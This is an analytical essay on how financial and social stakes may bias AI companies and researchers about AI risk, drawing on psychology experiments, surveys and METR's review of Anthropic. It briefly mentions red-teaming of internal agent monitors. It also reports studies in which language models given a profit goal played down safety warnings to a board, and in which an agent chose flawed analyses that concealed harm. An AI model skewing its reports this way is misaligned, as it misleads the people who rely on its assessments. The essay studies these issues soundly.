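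METR's record suggests that it will criticise Anthropic anyway. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor AI agents inside the company and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's list of its work. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and too crudely worded to show much. METR also thought the company had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research well before it could do all of it.

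In the autumn METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR had spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's AI development, though it stressed how uncertain this was. The data covered unreleased models, which outsiders could not have measured.

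That review was separate from the work of the six embedded evaluators. McCandlish said the review had begun well before Amodei's promise, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). It is still the best available evidence of what close access can produce and of its limits. METR published a conclusion that embarrassed Anthropic weeks before the company's stock market listing, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported.

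McCandlish defended the removals by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because publishing ways to speed up progress would defeat the purpose of the review. But Anthropic would also have wanted to keep the same details secret for purely commercial reasons, and readers cannot tell how much each reason mattered. They have to trust METR's judgement, and METR acknowledged that this was less than ideal.

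Bank examiners also report to a regulator that can order a bank to change course, whereas METR's staff can only publish what they find. If METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was about to train or release something dangerous, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer would still decide whether to go ahead.

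## How does a stake in the answer change what people believe?

Executives who stand to lose a fortune from a delay, as Anthropic's do, could hide a danger they know about. They could also come to believe sincerely that the danger is small, because they want it to be. Rules against lying don't prevent this motivated reasoning, since the people doing it believe what they say.

### How people reach the conclusion they want

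The psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular conclusion. On her account, people with a preferred conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. They feel objective because they do not notice that their wishes influence which facts come to mind.

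In some of the experiments she reviewed, researchers led students to believe that either introversion or extraversion helped people succeed academically. Students who thought introversion helped were quicker to remember times when they had been introverted. Extraverts in that group saw themselves as a little less extraverted, but still as much more extraverted than introverts saw themselves. Their wishes changed how they saw themselves only as far as they could remember behaviour that fit. Wishes have more influence when the question is vague. People are more likely to rate themselves above average on a loosely defined trait such as sensitivity, and the tendency weakens when researchers give them a specific definition.

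Bias can affect how people search for evidence, as it did with the students' memories, and how hard they check what they find. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, showed 48 students two studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, one finding that it did and the other that it did not. Supporters and opponents each thought the study that agreed with them was better done, although the researchers had swapped the methods between the two findings so that neither had an advantage.

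People may also stop searching sooner when they like the answer. Ditto and Lopez (1992), in *Motivated Skepticism*, had students test their saliva for a fictitious enzyme deficiency, using paper that never changed colour. Those who believed unchanged paper meant they had the deficiency waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to repeat the test. Repeating a test is good practice, but repeating only those with unwelcome results will produce too many welcome ones.

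*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reports that researchers still disagree about whether a material reward can cause motivated reasoning by itself, or only when the answer also affects how people see themselves. If self-image matters most, a scientist who sold all their shares in a company might still find it hard to believe that their life's work was dangerous.

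### Cognitive dissonance and moral disengagement

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs or with their good opinion of themselves. They can relieve it by changing the belief. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students to tell the next participant that a dull task was enjoyable. Students paid $1 later rated the task 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, while students who had not told the lie rated it −0.45. Students paid $20 had a better excuse for lying and rated it about −0.05.

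By 1990, according to Kunda, most researchers thought dissonance arose only when people freely chose to do something with foreseeable bad consequences. That would describe anyone who had chosen to build a technology they knew might be dangerous. However, a large replication has cast doubt on the role of choice. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis and colleagues (2024) had nearly 4,900 people in 39 laboratories write essays, most of them arguing against their own views. Those who argued against their views moved towards what they had written, but people with a free choice moved no further than people with little choice. Dissonance research supplied much of Kunda's evidence, so this result weakens her case, though it does not affect the experiments on memory.

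Moral disengagement, a term from the psychologist Albert Bandura, affects how much people blame themselves more than what they believe. People who think it wrong to cause harm may excuse their own part in it by pointing to a higher purpose, using mild words for it, spreading the responsibility or comparing themselves with somebody worse. An engineer could judge a risk correctly and still feel no duty to act. But an excuse can also be a sound argument. The claim that a less careful company would build the same thing anyway is a comparison of the kind Bandura described, and it may be true.

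### What a small bias does to a belief

Suppose two people each think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. They then see three independent warning signs, each three times as likely to appear if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. They should update their beliefs using Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability for doing so. A 10 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 9, and each sign triples the odds, to 3 to 9, then 9 to 9, then 27 to 9, which is a 75 per cent chance.

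One of the two weighs the signs correctly. The other finds a plausible reason to doubt each sign and treats it as only 1.5 times as likely to appear if the model is dangerous as if it is safe.

| Signs seen | Belief in the danger, weighing each sign correctly | Belief in the danger, weighing each sign too lightly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 25% | 14% |
| Two | 50% | 20% |
| Three | 75% | 27% |

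The biased person becomes more worried with each sign, and could honestly claim to have considered all the evidence and changed their mind because of it. None of their individual judgements looks outrageous. But they would need to see eight such signs to become about as worried (74 per cent) as the other person was after three. If the two had agreed beforehand to stop work once the danger seemed more likely than not, the biased person would carry on after the third sign, when the other person would stop.

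### Why disagreement does not prove bias

An unbiased person who initially put the chance of danger at only 1.4 per cent, and then weighed all three signs correctly, would also end at 27 per cent.

A person who began at 10 per cent but doubted the sources would do the same. Suppose each sign is a warning from a different tester. A careful tester warns 60 per cent of the time when a model is dangerous and 20 per cent of the time when it is safe. An alarmist warns 60 per cent of the time either way. Someone who thinks each tester is equally likely to be careful or alarmist should expect a warning 60 per cent of the time from a dangerous model and 40 per cent of the time from a safe one. For that person, each warning really is only 1.5 times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe.

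*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* shows that for anyone whose wishes affect their beliefs, there is an imaginary unbiased reasoner who would believe the same things after seeing any piece of evidence. So we cannot tell which of two groups is biased by comparing how they respond to the same news. The death penalty experiment has this weakness, because a student who already had good reasons to believe in deterrence might sensibly doubt a study that found no deterrent effect. Equally, a belief that could have come from unbiased reasoning may still be the result of bias.

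*The Fake News Effect* (2020) suggests that people judge the sources of news, as well as the news itself, by what they want to believe. A manager who dismisses a critical evaluator as an alarmist may be right, or may think so because the evaluation was unwelcome.

Researchers can test whether a motive affects beliefs by changing the motive and holding everything else constant. *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* (Merola) makes this point about political beliefs, which are hard to test cleanly because nobody can assign people a political party at random. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) uses the order of information instead. An unbiased reasoner who receives the same facts in a different order should reach the same belief. If people reach a different belief when they learn which side they are on before reading the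 facts rather than after, their motive has probably affected how they read.

### The bargaining experiments

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues used both random assignment and order in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Pairs of people took opposite sides in a motorcyclist's $100,000 lawsuit against a car driver. Both received the same 27 pages of testimony, adapted from a real Texas case. They predicted what a judge had awarded the motorcyclist, with a small bonus for coming within $5,000, and then had 30 minutes to agree a settlement. Every five minutes without an agreement added legal fees, and if they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

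Pairs who learned which side they were on before reading the testimony failed to settle 28 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for pairs who learned it only after reading the testimony and making their predictions.

The researchers assigned roles at random, so different prior beliefs cannot explain the gap. Playing the motorcyclist also gave participants no information about what a judge had decided. Autor (2006), in his lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, points out that the timing no longer seemed to matter once the researchers controlled for the gap between the two sides' perceptions. This suggests that knowing their side changed how people read the case, and that the different readings then prevented a settlement. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, likewise concluded that the bias comes from people evaluating information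 selectively.

The stakes were tiny, since the whole $100,000 was worth $10 to the participants. Larger stakes could strengthen the wish to win but also give people more reason to be careful. Babcock and Loewenstein describe a study of real disputes between Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards, which found a similar bias in what each side thought was fair. That study was not an experiment, and Autor notes that the negotiators may have described a fair deal strategically instead of saying what they believed.

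### Auditors and drug trials

Auditors have an interest in pleasing the companies whose accounts they check. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous sets of accounts. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the other half imagined that they had been hired by a firm doing business with it. On average, those who imagined working for the company were 30 per cent more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules.

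The auditors in the earlier experiment could have been saying what a client would want to hear while privately thinking otherwise. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested this in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*. They asked people who had advised one side of a deal to also give a private judgement, and paid them to be accurate. The private judgements still favoured the side they had advised, so they had apparently come to believe their own advice. Professional training did not protect the auditors from bias, but neither study included the lawsuits and loss of reputation that can follow a bad audit.

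Drug trials involve much more money. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. It combined earlier comparisons of sponsored and independent trials. Trials sponsored by a manufacturer were 27 per cent more likely to report that its product worked, and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent trials found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The conclusions of sponsored trials also matched their own results less often.

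The review found no sign that sponsored trials were worse on the usual measures of quality, and sponsored trials were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was receiving which treatment. A sponsor can get a favourable result from a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a weak alternative, or by leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. Sponsors may also have chosen to test drugs that were more likely to work. The review is good evidence that sponsorship and results go together, but it cannot separate sincere bias from deliberate choices or the selection of better drugs. The mismatch between results and conclusions is the most suggestive finding, because better drugs would not explain it.

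### What reduces the bias

Warning people about the bias does not seem to help. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, report that telling negotiators about it changed neither the bias nor the number of settlements. The negotiators expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. In the same lawsuit experiment, now with 49 pairs of business students, about half the pairs did this before negotiating. One of these 23 pairs (4 per cent) failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26 (35 per cent). With so few pairs, the true effect could be a good deal smaller. The average gap between the two sides' predictions of the award was also smaller, at about $4,700 compared with $21,800. The instructions also mentioned that judges' rulings are often worse than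 people expect, which may have lowered expectations directly. But earlier experiments had found that considering the opposite view reduced several other biases, including overconfidence.

People can also become more careful when they expect to justify a judgement to others. Kunda cites experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which this worked only if people knew they would have to justify their judgement before they saw the evidence. Telling them afterwards made no difference, much as learning their side late did little harm to the negotiators. A company that wants a careful safety assessment should therefore tell its assessors at the start that outsiders will question them.

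Intelligence and training may not protect people from motivated reasoning. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan writes that motives can steer slow, deliberate thought too, and that expert scientists sometimes reason this way. Some researchers have suggested that clever people are more biased because they are better at making excuses for their beliefs. *Bayesian or biased?* found little evidence of this for political beliefs. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up with beliefs closer to those Bayes' theorem implies.

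Medical researchers have tried to limit bias by registering trials. Before a trial begins, they publish which result will count as success, so they can't later choose whichever measure looks best. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large US government-funded trials of treatments for heart and blood vessel disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration became usual, 17 showed a significant benefit (57 per cent), compared with only two of the 25 published later (8 per cent).

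Registration may not have caused all of this fall. Standard care for heart disease also improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. Still, the fall is very large, and the share of trials that compared a treatment with a placebo hardly changed. The trials were publicly funded, so profit was not the main motive, and the earlier successes may have been partly due to researchers' ordinary wish for a positive result. AI companies' safety frameworks resemble registration when they define a dangerous test result in advance, but a company can rewrite its framework after seeing how its models perform.

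Disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it close up. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if they kept this secret and about $24 if they disclosed it. Advisers may have exaggerated more after disclosure because they felt free to, or because they expected listeners to discount their advice. Listeners did discount it, but by too little, and they guessed higher than listeners who didn't know about the conflict.

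Disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it. A safety researcher whose pay is mostly company shares may not have that option.

### Language models with a profit goal

AI companies increasingly use language models to help assess their own work, and OpenAI says it has automated part of its safety testing. A model's instructions can include its operator's business goals, even though the model itself has no financial stake.

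*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) gave eight language models three fictional documents from a maker of household cleaning products. In one, injuries at work had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, and the safety coordinator noted that the total was still too low to require a report to the board. The other two also paired an ambiguous warning with reassurance from a company expert. In a third of the 3,600 trials, the model's instructions contained only its role and the company's policies. The rest added a paragraph that named profit as the model's primary objective and warned against both needless alarms and missed risks.

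With the main version of that paragraph, the models accepted the reassurance 6.8 percentage points more often. They recommended telling the board in 60.5 per cent of trials, down from 74.4 per cent, and rated the same facts as less severe. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they mentioned the risk there more than 99 per cent of the time, with or without the profit goal. With the goal, they cited money more often as a reason to dismiss the risk and less often as a reason to report it.

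This is motivated reasoning, according to So, who compares it with Kunda's account. A simpler explanation is that the models were following instructions to put profit first. But a safety goal worded just as strongly made almost no difference, So replies, whereas it would have made a model that merely followed instructions more cautious. That reply is not conclusive, because every prompt already included company policies that required the models to report worrying safety trends, and a safety goal may have added little. The severity ratings are also ambiguous, as So acknowledges, because a model could have taken "severity" to mean the effect on the business. The board would hear about fewer risks under any of these explanations.

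The effect varied widely between models. OpenAI's o4-mini accepted the reassurance about 21 percentage points more often with the profit goal, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and two other models hardly changed. In a small follow-up, letting o4-mini reason for longer reduced this difference to about 3 points. All eight models were small or fairly old by late 2026, so the results may not apply to the models AI companies now use for their own assessments.

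Newer models can show a different bias, towards what they already treat as likely. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four of them invented health records in which an exposure caused cancer. The numbers stayed the same, but the exposure was labelled sometimes as alcohol and sometimes as a Covid-19 vaccine. Beforehand, all four models had rated alcohol as the more likely cause. Claude Opus 4.8 chose a flawed analysis that hid the harm in 6 per cent of runs about alcohol and 66 per cent of runs about the vaccine.

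Yang could also examine the steps behind each answer, which is rarely possible with people. After running the correct analysis, Opus 4.8 ran on average about one more command when the label was alcohol and more than four when it was the vaccine. Yang then created records with no real harm, in which the same flawed analysis showed harm that wasn't there. With these records, another model, GLM-5.2, chose the flawed analysis in 20 per cent of alcohol runs and never for the vaccine, the reverse of its earlier preference. If it had sincerely held a view about how to study vaccines, it should have used the same method both times. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the flawed analysis for either label, so the bias is not inevitable.

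Clearer instructions reduced the problem but didn't remove it. When Yang specified which effect to measure and pointed out which data came from after the exposure, the gap between GLM-5.2's conclusions about alcohol and the vaccine fell from 88 to 54 percentage points. A company can also check whether its business goals bias a model by giving the model the same documents with and without those goals in its instructions. Repeating the main experiment's 3,600 trials would cost about $123, by So's estimate.

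## Do AI researchers misjudge the risks of their own work?

Most people in the bargaining and auditing experiments had a few dollars or an imaginary client at stake. A researcher at a leading AI company may own shares worth millions, and their friendships, reputation and years of work may also depend on the company. If having a stake makes people underestimate a risk, researchers with more to lose should give lower estimates of AI's dangers than equally knowledgeable researchers with less to lose.

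Company researchers and academics are hard to compare, because company researchers see unreleased models that academics don't, and people choose where to work partly because of what they already believe. A good test would be to survey the same people before and after they joined an AI company, or before and after a share sale made some of them rich. The main surveys of AI researchers instead compare different people at one time, so they can show the pattern that bias would produce but not what caused it.

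A stake in AI could also bias researchers towards two beliefs. One is that AI will soon be very powerful, which makes their work seem more important and their shares more valuable. The other is that people can control it, which makes the work easier to justify. The first belief tends to raise their estimate of the danger and the second tends to lower it, so the two biases could offset each other and go unnoticed if researchers are asked only one question about catastrophe.

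### Surveys of researchers

The research group AI Impacts runs the best-known surveys. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), it wrote to people who had published at any of six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them replied, a response rate of 15 per cent. The invitations described the subject only vaguely, so that people with strong views would not be more likely than others to reply.

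When asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, researchers gave a median answer of 5 per cent and an average of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Grace and colleagues found that researchers in industry and in universities gave the same median. People who had thought more about the question gave a median of 9 per cent, perhaps because thinking about it made them more worried, or because those who were already worried gave it more thought.

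The equal medians are evidence against a large effect of working in industry. But "industry" includes many companies that do not build frontier models, and many people answer such questions with a round number like 5, which can hide smaller differences.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. This time the median was 10 per cent and the average 18 per cent, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. About a tenth of the people invited took part, so some of the rise could be due to who replied.

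*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey of the beliefs behind such estimates. The 111 respondents included 73 academics, 18 people in industry and 10 AI safety researchers. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for four of them.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
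|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

Bias could explain why people in industry were slightly less worried about catastrophe than academics, but not why they were also slightly less confident about turning AI off and slightly more positive about safety work. Only 18 people were in industry, so chance could easily explain all of these differences. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is much larger on the first and third statements.

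Field also asked how soon people should build AI that does science better than the best human scientists. In industry, 36 per cent said it should be built as fast as possible, compared with 23 per cent of academics and none of the safety researchers. The industry percentages are consistent with a group of only 14 people, and if two fewer of them had given that answer, the gap with academics would have disappeared.

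Another possible reason for low concern is not knowing the research, which Field suggests explains some of the scepticism. Of the survey participants who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than humans, 15 per cent thought we could always turn a badly behaved AI off, compared with 41 per cent of those who didn't know it. But the survey also gave participants a randomly chosen passage to read, and even the passages arguing that AI was dangerous barely changed their views. A short passage teaches people little, though. The gap between the two groups could also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary.

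*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports the clearest difference between industry and universities, based on a much larger survey of 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. Researchers in companies were more likely than those in universities to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Either bias or a selection effect could explain this.

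When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what worried them most, only 3 per cent named existential risk, meaning a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. Malicious use, accidental misuse and misinformation came up far more often. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

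### Company researchers who worry more

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could take over AI research itself. Twenty of the researchers considered this one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers at frontier companies took the prospect seriously and discussed it regularly at work, with their leaders' encouragement, while academics were more sceptical. A simple theory of bias would predict nearly the reverse, with company researchers the more sceptical group.

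The company researchers said they had watched models improve quickly and had seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and in which people remember decades of broken promises about AI. One doctoral student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought academics feared for their funding. Academics may therefore have their own reasons to dismiss the danger.

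The sample is small. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and ten of them came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. Some participants pointed out that people who strongly believe in AI's potential tend to join frontier companies. Company researchers may be right about automated research because they see more evidence, or they may be too ready to believe in it because it makes their work seem more important.

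Forecasts of AI capabilities are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe. In 2023, researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that an internal model had solved a Millennium problem, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. A year earlier, a quarter of the experts in one survey had put the chance of AI solving one by 2040 at just 30 per cent, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

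If OpenAI's claim holds up, many researchers badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Financial interest does not explain this mistake well, because most of them would have benefited more from optimism about AI's abilities. The mistake could still have made them underestimate dangers that only very capable systems pose.

### What researchers have at stake

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares. Anthropic's value rose about 375-fold between September 2023 and the run-up to its stock market listing, which would have turned $100,000 of shares into $37.5 million if the company had issued no new ones. It issued many, so the real figure would be lower, but a long-serving employee's shares could still be worth more than decades of salary. Someone hired in 2026 would have much less to gain.

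Researchers could lose more than money. An OpenAI employee who posts as leogao, replying to the online essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, guessed that many senior colleagues no longer work mainly for money, but because they want to achieve something great in machine learning, enjoy writing code, or like being part of something important. Their closest friends may also be colleagues, who would take doubts about the work as criticism of their own choices.

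Researchers outside the leading companies depend on the industry too. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Most of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities. A doctoral student who hopes for a company job already has a stake in the industry's success. If that stake affects beliefs, academics and company researchers could share a bias that comparing the two groups would not reveal.

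### The reasons researchers give

The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed researchers at frontier companies off the record about their hopes and fears. She told Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that almost all of them expected AI to displace many workers within a few years. When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, most said they had no idea.

Some researchers continued anyway because they believed AI would do humanity a great deal of good. Others thought its development was inevitable, or wanted to secure their own future before automation created a "permanent underclass". A small minority didn't mind whether humans stayed in control, or preferred that they did not. Sun interviewed friends, acquaintances and strangers, so her interviews don't show how common each reason is among researchers.

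According to leogao, people at OpenAI justify their work by saying that someone else would do it if they didn't. This is often nearly true of one engineer, because a well-funded company can hire somebody almost as good. It is less convincing for a large group, because a company could not quickly replace a thousand experienced researchers. The threat of a mass departure helped reverse the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman in 2023.

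Some researchers stay because they think their own work makes AI safer. In an interview series reported by Smartmania, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 per cent or more, and says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong encouraged viewers of the series to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks companies exaggerate how much competition constrains them and could stop unilaterally.

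It is hard for outsiders to judge whether researchers are right to believe their work is useful. A safety researcher may prevent an accident that nobody else would have, but may also make it easier for the company to release a stronger model. Another commenter on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* found it worrying that staff at many companies all think their own employer would use power better than whoever replaced it. They can't all work for the most responsible company, though some of them may be right.

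### How careful people can make a careless company

The essay argues that a company can take risks that almost all its employees would reject. In its example, a company must either accept a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world or lose 20 per cent of its market share. A company that cared only about money would take the risk because, like Shavell's judgment-proof defendants, it would count a catastrophe as no worse than its own bankruptcy.

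Hiring is one way such a company could end up with staff who go along with the gamble. Suppose 100 qualified researchers disagree about the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and the more worried they are, the less likely they are to accept a job building it. The numbers below are invented.

| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Researchers | Share who accept a job | Number hired |
|---|---|---|---|
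| 2% | 40 | 90% | 36 |
| 10% | 30 | 60% | 18 |
| 25% | 20 | 30% | 6 |
| 60% | 10 | 10% | 1 |

The average estimate is about 15 per cent among all 100 researchers but only about 8 per cent among the 61 who take the job. If the most worried employee then resigns, along with three of those who put the risk at 25 per cent, the average falls to about 6 per cent, even though nobody has changed their mind. If the company asked its staff whether the risk was above 10 per cent, their answer would differ from that of the whole field.

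AI companies can end up with few worried employees even if no manager rejects worried applicants. According to leogao, people who fear AI refuse to join OpenAI, and many who do join become stressed and leave. He guesses that the vast majority of his colleagues don't regard extinction from AI as a serious possibility, and that perhaps most don't take even human-level AI seriously. This is one employee's impression, but he had little to gain from sharing it.

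Selection can also bring people who worry about AI risk into AI companies. According to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, OpenAI and Anthropic began with a mission to avoid an AI catastrophe and attracted many people who shared it. If some companies attract worried people and others repel them, industry as a whole could closely resemble academia in a survey even though individual companies differ greatly.

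Division of labour could keep employees from seeing the whole danger. One team might know that a model can find security flaws while another knows that it sometimes ignores instructions, and neither might connect the two facts. But leogao doubts that secrecy between teams explains much at OpenAI. In his experience, teams fail to talk mainly because the company is large and has roughly doubled in size every year.

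He thinks promotion matters more. The company rewards work that is obviously useful to it, so safety research does better if it also improves a product or prevents an embarrassing failure. This gives researchers a reason to study today's chatbots instead of systems that might become dangerous later. A sensible manager might make each of these decisions without meaning to neglect the larger risk.

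Employees who see the danger still face a coordination problem. If one objects, the company can move or replace that person and carry on. Keeping quiet can therefore seem reasonable to each employee, even when most would refuse to do the work if they knew others would join them.

### The price of dissent

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

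Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he had not known about the threat, and that it embarrassed him. Vox then reported that he had signed company documents giving OpenAI broad power over former employees' shares. A chief executive may, however, sign documents without studying every clause. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

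Such agreements made it expensive for the people who knew most about OpenAI to say what they believed about AI, so outsiders could have mistaken their silence for confidence. The threat could have this effect without changing anyone's beliefs, and even if OpenAI never carried it out.

It is harder to say whether researchers lose their jobs for raising concerns, because a company can have several reasons for dismissing someone. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its safety team, in April 2024. He said the stated reason was that he had shared a planning document with outside researchers, and that he had earlier angered managers by warning the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. leogao calls the circumstances complicated and knows of no other colleague who could be said to have lost a job for acting on fears about extinction.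 He says worried people more often feel sidelined and leave. Reports of dismissals among OpenAI's safety staff in autumn 2026 raise the same difficulty.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 was unusually public. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI were playing down how powerful their systems would become, and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on steering future AI systems, backed him within minutes and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent.

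Coxon and leogao describe AI developers' beliefs quite differently, perhaps because each was describing the people he knew best. Hubinger's prompt support also suggests that a senior Anthropic researcher could by then say alarming things in public without expecting to lose his job.

### Employees who argue for slowing

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in favour of slower development. The number of signatures suggests that a financial stake does not always blind people to danger. But the people who signed already agreed with the letter, so it is not evidence of what their colleagues thought. An employee also gives up less by signing than by resigning, and risks less when a thousand others sign.

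Some employees say they would give up much more. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 per cent better chance of surviving AI, Hindustan Times reported. Nobody can offer him that bargain, so his statement is weaker evidence than Kokotajlo's refusal to sign. But shares are worth nothing to an owner who expects to die, so an employee who took the danger seriously would have a selfish reason, as well as a moral one, to want it reduced.

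Concern also extends beyond company staff. More than half of the AI researchers in a survey reported in November 2026 wanted to slow or stop frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Many of them presumably depend on the field for their living, so their answers are evidence against a bias strong enough to stop researchers from seeing any problem. They could still be biased, because people can favour slowing and still underestimate the danger.

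### Bias among those who warn

People who warn about AI also have careers and reputations at stake. Many safety organisations depend on donors who give because they think AI is dangerous. Such an organisation would have trouble raising money if it concluded that the danger was negligible, and its staff might have to find other work. Kokotajlo gave up a great deal to leave OpenAI, but he then founded the AI Futures Project, which is known for a scenario in which AI exterminates humanity. It would now be awkward for him to decide that the danger was small.

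Safety staff at AI companies face pressure towards both high and low estimates of risk. Hubinger's job exists because people think future AI systems may be hard to control, so a high estimate makes his work seem more important. But his employer's success depends on customers and investors believing it can control those systems. Outsiders cannot tell from his position alone which way any bias would push him.

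Selection effects are easy to see among people who attend events about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at one such event at Harvard University gave a median estimate of 50 per cent for extinction or severe disempowerment before hearing the speakers, compared with 5 per cent among the researchers in the 2023 survey. The event took place more than two years after the survey and the question was worded slightly differently, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend. Similarly, most of the safety researchers in Field's survey came from a single AI safety fellowship.

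People who worry about AI can also reinforce one another's views. Sun told Qureshi that in much of Silicon Valley, "doomer" is a low-status label that discourages young people from working on safety. But among people who have built their friendships around preventing a catastrophe, it may be embarrassing to seem unworried. Someone who publicly lowers their estimate of the risk could disappoint friends, encourage opponents and appear to have wasted years. Worried people might also look harder for flaws in good news about AI than in bad news, and give too little weight to the diseases that faster progress could cure.

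Surveys may reflect the concerns of the people who design them. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts, which they describe as focused on existential risk, for asking researchers to estimate the probability of human extinction. They argue that this treats AI researchers as experts on a question nobody can answer, and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. The criticism is partly justified, since a respondent who has never considered extinction may write 5 per cent just to avoid ruling it out. But choosing to ask about everyday harms also affects the result, and people who had thought more about extinction gave higher estimates.

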